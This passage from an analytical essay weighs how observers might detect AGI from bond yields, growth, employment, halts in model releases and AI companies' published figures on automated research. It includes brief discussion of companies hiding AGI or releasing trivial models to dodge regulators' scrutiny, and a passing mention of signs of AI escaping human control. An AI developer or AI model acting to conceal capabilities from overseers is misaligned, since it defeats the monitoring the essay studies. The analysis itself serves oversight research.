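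The interest-rate argument predicts the opposite, because yields should rise if good news about AI makes people expect to be richer. Taken literally, a simple version of the theory implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that investors became so much gloomier about growth as the models improved.

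Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. Investors may expect AI to make most households poorer, as in Maresca's later model. The gains may go to rich people who save most of what they receive, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Faster growth might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence for this last explanation is weak, because the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

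*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) casts doubt on how general the effect is. It examined yields over the 15 trading days before and after 47 model releases. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the releases of 24 closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, and rose by about the same amount around the releases of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

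Forecasts of AGI shifted by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so bond investors were probably responding to something other than AGI's timing, perhaps who would profit from the models or how much companies would borrow to use them. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, a distinction that matters a great deal in Andrews and Farboodi's results. Both studies rely on a few dozen dates with overlapping windows, and data from more releases may change their results.

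Investors seem to take AI seriously. But if yields might either rise or fall as AGI approaches, a change in yields has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Share prices are no clearer a signal, since Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index and Nvidia's shares mostly behaved the same around model releases as at other times.

### The rise in real yields in 2026

Real interest rates have risen since the forum post. The American 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), compared with 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 30-year real yield had reached about 3% by August. Chinn (2026) showed in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year yields after February 2026 was in real yields, so higher expected inflation explains little of the recent increase.

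The 30-year real yield has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since 2022, slightly more than Chow and colleagues' model predicts for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. At first sight, this rise matches what the theory predicts for a world approaching AGI.

But a simpler explanation is heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, which investors and analysts mainly blamed for the rise in bond yields, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in the whole of 2025. The US government was running a deficit of around 6% of GDP. Investors also expected central banks to raise rates.

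Borrowing by AI companies makes interest rates harder to interpret as a signal of AGI, because it raises rates whether or not the companies' data centres ever produce AGI. Investors demand higher returns to buy so many bonds, even if they think AI is overrated.

The economist Robin Brooks doubts that this borrowing has had much effect on yields. AI shares fell sharply in early November as investors worried about stricter rules for data centres. If the AI boom had been holding yields up, yields should have fallen too. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that they hardly moved and concluded that government deficits were the main cause of high yields.

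One week is limited evidence, though, and yields had earlier moved in the opposite direction. On 15 October, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10%, even though two reports showed higher inflation than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to worries about AI.

The level of real yields is also consistent with ordinary growth. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, a real rate of 2.91% implies expected growth of 1.9%. An investment manager quoted by Robertson put actual American growth at 1.5% to 2%. This match is weak evidence because the rule is crude, and it gave too high a rate in 2022. A real yield of 8% or 10% would be far more informative, because deficits alone probably couldn't explain it unless investors also feared a government default.

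### Economic growth

Investors can respond to AGI before it exists, but AGI can affect growth only after people put it to work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' own declarations of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. His proposed benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. At that rate it would double in about seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%. Nadella had a commercial reason to favour a demanding test, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI then included an AGI clause.

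World economic growth of 10% a year would be an excellent signal of AGI, since almost nothing else could cause it. The same growth in one country would be much weaker evidence. China grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Ireland's GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved assets there on paper.

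Nadella's benchmark would usually fail to detect AGI, at least for the first few years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that world growth has a 2% chance of reaching 10% in the year after AGI first exists, and a 0.01% chance in a year without AGI. The likelihood ratio is 200, so seeing such growth would raise a 10% probability of AGI to about 96%, but not seeing it would lower the probability only to 9.8%.

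**Slow adoption** is one reason AGI might not show up in these signals. Businesses would have to reorganise their work around it, as factories did with electric power, and hospitals and banks would need regulators' approval to use it widely.

A chip shortage could delay adoption even among customers who want to use an AGI. If the world's spare chips could run only a million copies, each doing one person's work, those copies could replace fewer than 1% of American workers. A company that kept the system for its own research would add even less to GDP at first, so growth figures are least useful in the situation the release-cessation test is meant to detect.

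Growth can also stay modest if AI transforms only part of the economy. If AI doubled output over five years in industries that make up a fifth of the economy, those industries would grow by about 15% a year. With the rest still growing at 2%, the whole economy would initially grow by about 4.6% a year. GDP may also understate the benefits. If AGI made good legal advice almost free, people would spend less on lawyers, and statisticians would find it hard to measure how much better off clients were.

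A lower growth threshold could give false alarms. Spending on building a data centre counts towards GDP whether or not its AI proves useful. Recoveries from recessions also produce a year or two of unusually fast growth. An observer who set the threshold at 5% in one country would detect AGI earlier than Nadella would, but would also wrongly announce it after many ordinary recessions.

### Productivity

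Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is closer to what AI is supposed to improve. It could rise even if total output didn't, for instance if people used AI to work shorter hours. It might reveal AGI sooner than growth would, but it has been slow to reflect new technology in the past. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the second half of the 1990s.

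Productivity gains measured on individual tasks can be much larger than those in the national figures. Korinek cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant completed their work 56% faster. But if programmers spend a third of their week writing code, a 56% gain in coding speed increases their total output by about 14%, and most workers aren't programmers. Programmers can also lose the time they save to meetings or to waiting for someone to approve their code.

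Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology. In 2020, American output per hour rose while the economy shrank. The pandemic had closed many restaurants and hotels, where output per hour is low, which raised the average. A recession can have a similar effect if companies dismiss their least productive workers first. One or two good quarters are therefore weak evidence of AGI, especially since statisticians often revise the figures later.

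### Employment

If AGI can do most paid work at a reasonable cost, employers should eventually need far fewer people. The American labour market in late 2026 showed little sign of this. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and employment fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That fall is far too small to distinguish from sampling error in a survey of about 160 million jobs.

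Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By the government's count, American employers have laid off or dismissed more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month in recent years, so companies attribute roughly one in 300 of these job losses to AI. Goldman also estimates that data centre construction has created 319,000 more jobs than the previous trend would have. AI may therefore have added jobs overall so far, though laid-off workers such as graphic designers are unlikely to move into construction trades.

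Companies' explanations for layoffs can overstate or understate the role of AI. A chief executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Some of the 208,000 layoffs would probably have happened without AI. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because they fear a public backlash, or may replace workers with AI by leaving jobs unfilled when people resign. A count of layoffs misses those lost jobs, as well as graduates who are not hired because AI now does junior work.

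The unemployment rate can miss people too, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose that 4 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed. If 2 of them give up looking, the rate falls from 4% to about 2%, although nobody has found a job. Someone relying on the rate alone might conclude that AI was doing no harm, even if those people gave up because they thought they couldn't compete with it. The share of all adults who have jobs avoids this problem, but it also falls as the population ages.

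Business cycles cause most of the false alarms. The United States has had a recession about every six years on average since 1945, and unemployment rises in nearly all of them. Suppose unemployment has a 10% chance of rising by 2 percentage points within a year without AGI, and a 20% chance with it. Such a rise would have a likelihood ratio of only 2, and would raise a 10% probability of AGI to 18%. High interest rates can also cause job losses at technology companies, which often depend on cheap finance, and those losses are easy to mistake for an effect of AI.

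An observer can separate the two causes to some extent by comparing jobs with output. In a recession, companies need fewer workers because they are selling less. With AGI, they could sell more while employing fewer people. The range of occupations affected also matters. Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, as one would expect from systems that are good at text, images and code. AGI should also reduce the demand for accountants, project managers and insurance underwriters, even while their employers are growing.

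## Weighing several signals together

Most signals of AGI are weak on their own, so an observer will want to combine them. This is straightforward when the signals have separate causes, but a single chip shortage or recession can produce several at once.

### The release-cessation test in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives a leading AI company a 5% chance of having AGI. Suppose also that the chance of halting releases within a year is 40% for a company with AGI and 10% for one without it.

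Bayes' rule gives the result, but it is easier to follow with 2,000 imaginary companies. Suppose 100 of them have AGI, and 40 of those halt model releases. Of the 1,900 without AGI, 190 halt. If an observer sees a company halt, it is therefore one of 230, and 40 of those, or about 17%, have AGI.

The halt more than triples the observer's estimate, but the company still probably doesn't have AGI. The estimate also depends heavily on how common the confounders are:

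| What the observer sees | Chance if AGI | Chance if no AGI | Probability of AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt, when confounders are rare | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| A halt, when confounders are common | 40% | 30% | 7% |
| Continued releases, when confounders are rare | 60% | 90% | 3% |
| Continued releases, when confounders are common | 60% | 70% | 4% |

If chip shortages and government orders raise the false-alarm rate to 30%, 570 companies without AGI halt releases alongside the 40 with it, so a halt is only slight evidence of AGI. Continued releases are weak evidence against AGI in both cases, because most companies with AGI would keep releasing models.

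The result also depends on the starting estimate. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, someone who began at 30% would reach 63% after a halt, while the first observer reached 17%. The two would disagree about whether the company had AGI even though they agreed on how strong the evidence was.

### Why likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied

Now suppose the company also sharply raises the price of its existing models. A company with AGI might do this to free chips for research. If a company with AGI has a 60% chance of raising prices this way and a company without AGI has a 20% chance, the price rise has a likelihood ratio of 3.

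If the two signals are independent, the observer can multiply the ratios. Among the companies that halted, 24 of the 40 with AGI and 38 of the 190 without it also raise their prices. Of the 62 companies that show both signals, 24 have AGI, so the probability of AGI rises from 17% to about 39%.

But a chip shortage can cause both a halt and a price rise. Suppose it caused 95 of the 190 halts without AGI, and 86 of those 95 companies also raised their prices. Of the other 95 companies, 19 raised theirs, which is the usual 20%. There are then 105 false alarms instead of 38, and the probability of AGI is 24 in 129, or about 19%, so the second signal adds almost nothing.

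The correct calculation uses the probability of the second signal given the first:

combined ratio = [P(halt | AGI) ÷ P(halt | no AGI)] × [P(price rise | halt, AGI) ÷ P(price rise | halt, no AGI)]

If the signals are independent, this is 4 × 3 = 12. With the shortage, it is about 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. The observer therefore has to estimate how often prices would rise among companies that had already halted releases for ordinary reasons, which is harder than estimating how often prices rise in general.

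Many other pairs of signals share a cause. A company that is short of cash may freeze hiring and close its consumer apps in the same month. Opinions can also depend on one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If ten commentators announce AGI after the same halt, an observer learns little more from all ten than from the first.

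One signal can make another more informative. Nearly every leading AI company is adding computing power, so this alone is no sign of AGI. But if a company has stopped releasing models, its growing computing power becomes useful evidence, because it makes a chip shortage a less likely explanation for the halt.

### How a known test changes behaviour

If investors, journalists or regulators took the release-cessation test seriously, companies would have reasons to influence the result. A company that wanted to hide AGI could keep releasing minor models, which would be easy because it could distil them from the stronger model. If this cut the chance of a visible halt given AGI from 40% to 10%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.

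A company without AGI could stop releasing models to look powerful, perhaps just before raising money, but its customers might then leave for a competitor with newer models. It would probably lose much less business by withholding one model, announcing how dangerous it is and selling the rest, as Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of doing with Mythos. An observer who waits for a complete halt should therefore worry mainly about missing hidden AGI, while one who counts every withheld model as a sign of AGI should worry mainly about being fooled by a bluff.

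The worst effect might be on safety. If halting model releases drew scrutiny from regulators, a company that ought to pause because it couldn't control a model might release something trivial to avoid it.

Sarma and colleagues discuss a similar problem with benchmarks, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that people try to optimise stops being a good measure of what it was meant to track. They also point out that a forecast can help make itself true. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but the industry then planned around it. The release-cessation test could become more accurate in a similar way, because more executives might keep AGI private if they came to believe that any sensible company would.

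### A stricter test

An observer could reduce false alarms by adding conditions:

1. Before the period begins, the observer names the companies, for example OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
2. The observer also fixes the length of the period, such as six months, and defines a release, for instance as a model that any customer can buy and that beats the company's previous best on an independent tester's index.
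3. The company's computing power and funding keep growing throughout.
4. No government order or request explains the halt.
5. There is positive evidence of unusual ability, such as results that the company's public models and known staff can't explain.

The first two conditions prevent the observer from choosing the test after seeing the result. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of halting model releases in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An observer who can pick the company and the dates afterwards will therefore often find a halt.

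*Agreement on AGI canary signals* (2023), a blog post about signs that AI is about to escape human control, gives another reason to decide in advance. People who name an event they don't expect, and agree to reconsider if it happens, make their view of the future refutable. A fixed rule will sometimes give a foolish answer, but nobody can change it afterwards. One participant in the interview study by Field and colleagues made a similar point about fixed limits on AI development, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

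Under the definition of a release, a company can't pass off a trivial model as a new one, but a company that is far enough ahead could still meet the definition with distilled models that beat its previous best.

The condition about computing power and funding rules out cases like Moonshot, which may have to delay models for lack of chips, and Inflection, which lost its team and changed its business. It doesn't rule out a safety pause, because a company can use the chips for something else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives figures for reinforcement learning after the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. An outsider who could see only the total would hardly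 have noticed the restriction. The six-month period protects better against this kind of error, since OpenAI released Astra within a month.

Positive evidence should come from several unrelated kinds of work. Suppose a company that had hired few people suddenly sold excellent tax software, designed a competitive chip and won regulators' approval for a drug. All three would be hard to explain without a broadly capable AI system, though the company might have quietly bought some of the work from others.

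The same 2,000 imaginary companies show what each condition might do. These numbers are also invented:

| Condition added | Companies with AGI that still qualify | Companies without AGI that still qualify | Probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases halt | 40 of 100 | 190 of 1,900 | 17% |
| Computing power and funding grow | 36 | 70 | 34% |
| No government order or request | 30 | 40 | 43% |
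| Unexplained results in several fields | 10 | 2 | 83% |

The stricter test cuts the false alarms from 190 to 2, but it misses 90 of the 100 companies with AGI, whereas the simple test missed 60. The extra misses could include a company that a government ordered to halt because it had discovered AGI there, even though such an order would be strong evidence of AGI. A negative result on the stricter test lowers the probability of AGI only from 5% to about 4.5%, so it is very weak evidence against AGI.

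The last condition affects the probability most and is the hardest to define. Anthropic and OpenAI both produced remarkable mathematics with unreleased models in 2026 while selling other models to the public. If a single proof were enough, perhaps 25 of the 30 remaining companies with AGI would qualify, along with 20 of the 40 without it. The probability that a qualifying company has AGI would then be 56% instead of 83%, although the test would miss fewer companies that have it.

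The better version depends on what the observer plans to do. A regulator deciding whether to ask a company some questions can tolerate false alarms and should prefer the simple test. A journalist about to report that a company has AGI should prefer the stricter one.

### Canaries

Other researchers have looked for signs in the capabilities of AI systems rather than the behaviour of companies. They often call these signs canaries, after the birds that coal miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas, which affected the birds first.

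The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a February 2020 article in MIT Technology Review by Etzioni, a computer scientist who then led the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni proposed several canaries, or early warning signs, of human-level AI: AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test. He rejected the full Turing test, in which a judge can't tell a computer from a person in conversation, because a system that passed it would already be human-level AI.

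Etzioni thought that a collapsing canary would leave "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on limits. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a system able to do a doctor's whole job would need so many abilities that AGI could not be far away. It compares waiting for the canaries to refusing to fund pandemic preparations until an epidemic has begun. This is a strong objection to relying on canaries as warnings, but it matters less for recognising AGI, because a late sign can still be good evidence.

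At least one of the warning signs that Etzioni called canaries has since appeared. When he told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, it had no answer. He wrote that a substantive conversation with Alexa on a rich topic would count as a canary. Chatbots have been able to hold such conversations for years, but people still disagree about whether AGI exists or is close. A commenter on the response had already noticed that GPT-2 raised the best score on questions like the one about the trophy from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for humans. Another thought the rigid format made these questions too easy to optimise for.

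Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method. Experts first list the milestones that might lead to some event, such as the arrival of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then map which milestones depend on which others. The canaries are the milestones that many others depend on. For example, methods for training neural networks with many layers arguably led to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

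Such a map could also help an observer avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Progress in images, translation and speech might have looked like three independent signs that AI was becoming more general, but much of it came from one advance in training. However, the map's accuracy depends on the experts who draw it, and Cremer and Whittlestone describe their method as a prototype.

### Milestones from the 2025 interviews

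Field and colleagues asked the researchers they interviewed for observable milestones towards automated AI research, and 22 of the 25 interviews covered the question. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. One professor suggested AI writing 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library used by many AI researchers. Researchers in five interviews mentioned "existence proofs", such as an AI system that trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost entirely by itself, even if it can't do so reliably. Others suggested measuring productivity directly, such as by looking for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive.

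Several participants wanted to track the length of tasks that AI can complete, as METR does. A scientist at a leading company assumed that this length would double every four months and guessed that it would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. That implies a length of about 1.25 hours in late summer 2025 and 40 hours in spring 2027, so the forecast can be checked, which is part of what makes it useful.

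Nearly all of these milestones concern coding and AI research. They would help an observer who defines AGI as recursive self-improvement, but a system could pass most of them and still be a poor nurse manager or salesperson. The exception is a start-up founder's suggestion to watch how uneven, or "spiky", models are. Current models are much better at mathematics than at creative writing, for example. If the weak areas caught up, that would be evidence of the breadth AGI requires.

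### RAND's indicators and the problem with trip wires

Sarma and colleagues drew up a table of indicators for RAND in five areas: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. Each indicator is relevant to a particular disagreement. For example, AI taking over more of AI research would support people who expect progress to accelerate, and a rise in national productivity would support those who expect the economy to adopt AI quickly.

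They advise against treating the indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy much. People struggle to choose thresholds in advance, argue about what they mean once AI crosses them, and can't foresee what response will be needed.

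Thresholds can quickly become outdated. The table described leading models as well below expert level on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although the best had already scored about 85%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize.

Even so, Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or the substantial automation of more than 50% of AI research. This is compatible with their warning about trip wires, because a trigger for reassessment commits people to reconsidering, but not to any particular action. The stricter release-cessation test could work the same way.

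They also rate how robust various signals are, giving high ratings to trends in computing power and investment and low ratings to forecasts of economic impact. These ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it shows whether AGI exists. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it would keep growing for a while whether or not a company had AGI.

### OpenAI's figures on automated research

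Direct measurement could answer some questions that outsiders now try to answer from hiring and release dates. OpenAI began publishing detailed figures on its own research in September 2026 and updated them in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task, by the time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
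|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for customers.

The doubling in seven months is impressive, but the 46% figure covers only tasks of a certain length that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents, so it isn't the share of the company's research that AI had automated. Researchers may choose tasks they expect the agents to manage, which would make the figure too high as a measure of research in general. They may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would make the figure understate progress. The 46% also isn't comparable with RAND's 50% trigger, which refers to the share of all AI research.

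Other figures are harder to interpret. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much research. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but so had the supply of chips. At list prices, the median researcher's use of agents rose from just over $600 a day in August to $2,400 in the November figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it does not measure how much the agents help.

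The September figures also showed that the agents still relied on people. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

Suppose a company with AGI had only a 5% chance of reporting such a low success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in its own speciality, and a company without AGI had a 95% chance. An observer who initially put the probability of AGI at 5% would lower it to about 0.3%. Continued releases lowered the same estimate only to 3%. These numbers are invented too, and they assume that the company reported its results honestly and included its best model. If OpenAI had a stronger system that only a few people could use, its average figures might not reveal it.

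People can also disagree about whether a measurement meets a threshold they defined in advance. Anthropic's safety policy refers to "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI has plausibly doubled the speed of progress compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In its filing before listing its shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's study of the company that it had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version.

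The threshold lies in the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports that METR also thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic and Cotra disagree about whether something has happened or is about to, which is a narrower disagreement than outsiders could have over a halt in releases, where they could disagree about whether anything has happened at all.

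### Who would report the figures

AI companies would have to do most of the reporting, because only they have the records. Sarma and colleagues consider indirect signals "far less reliable" and want companies to track how many experiments agents run and for how long, how much code the agents write, how often they make mistakes, and which research problems people give them.

A company that reports alone might help its rivals, alarm the public or invite regulation. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which every company might be willing to report if the others did, but none wants to go first. They suggest a voluntary industry commitment or an agreement that the government helps to arrange.

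OpenAI was the first to publish detailed figures, and it argues that all companies, including itself, should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. But it also intends to balance openness against security and the protection of proprietary information, so it can still omit whatever would be most revealing. Nearly all the participants in the interview study favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. A scientist at a leading company thought verifying that companies were obeying such limits would be "a nightmare", but checking their figures could be just as difficult.

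Companies could also inflate their figures to impress investors, by counting easy tasks or overestimating how long a person would need for them, or understate them to avoid regulation. Inspectors with access to the records could catch some of this. False statements to shareholders can lead to lawsuits, so figures in a listed company's filings deserve more trust than those in a blog post.

Second-hand accounts can also introduce errors. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems. OpenAI's own post mentions falling attendance at several teams' office hours, but only one team that had stopped holding them.

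Regular reporting would create a new signal, because outsiders would notice if it ended. A company that had published its automation figures every few months and then stopped would resemble the physicists whose papers on fission disappeared from the journals. Outsiders would need to scrutinise the silence as carefully as a halt in model releases. The company might be hiding a breakthrough, but it might also have had a bad quarter, or its lawyers might have advised it to say less before a share sale.
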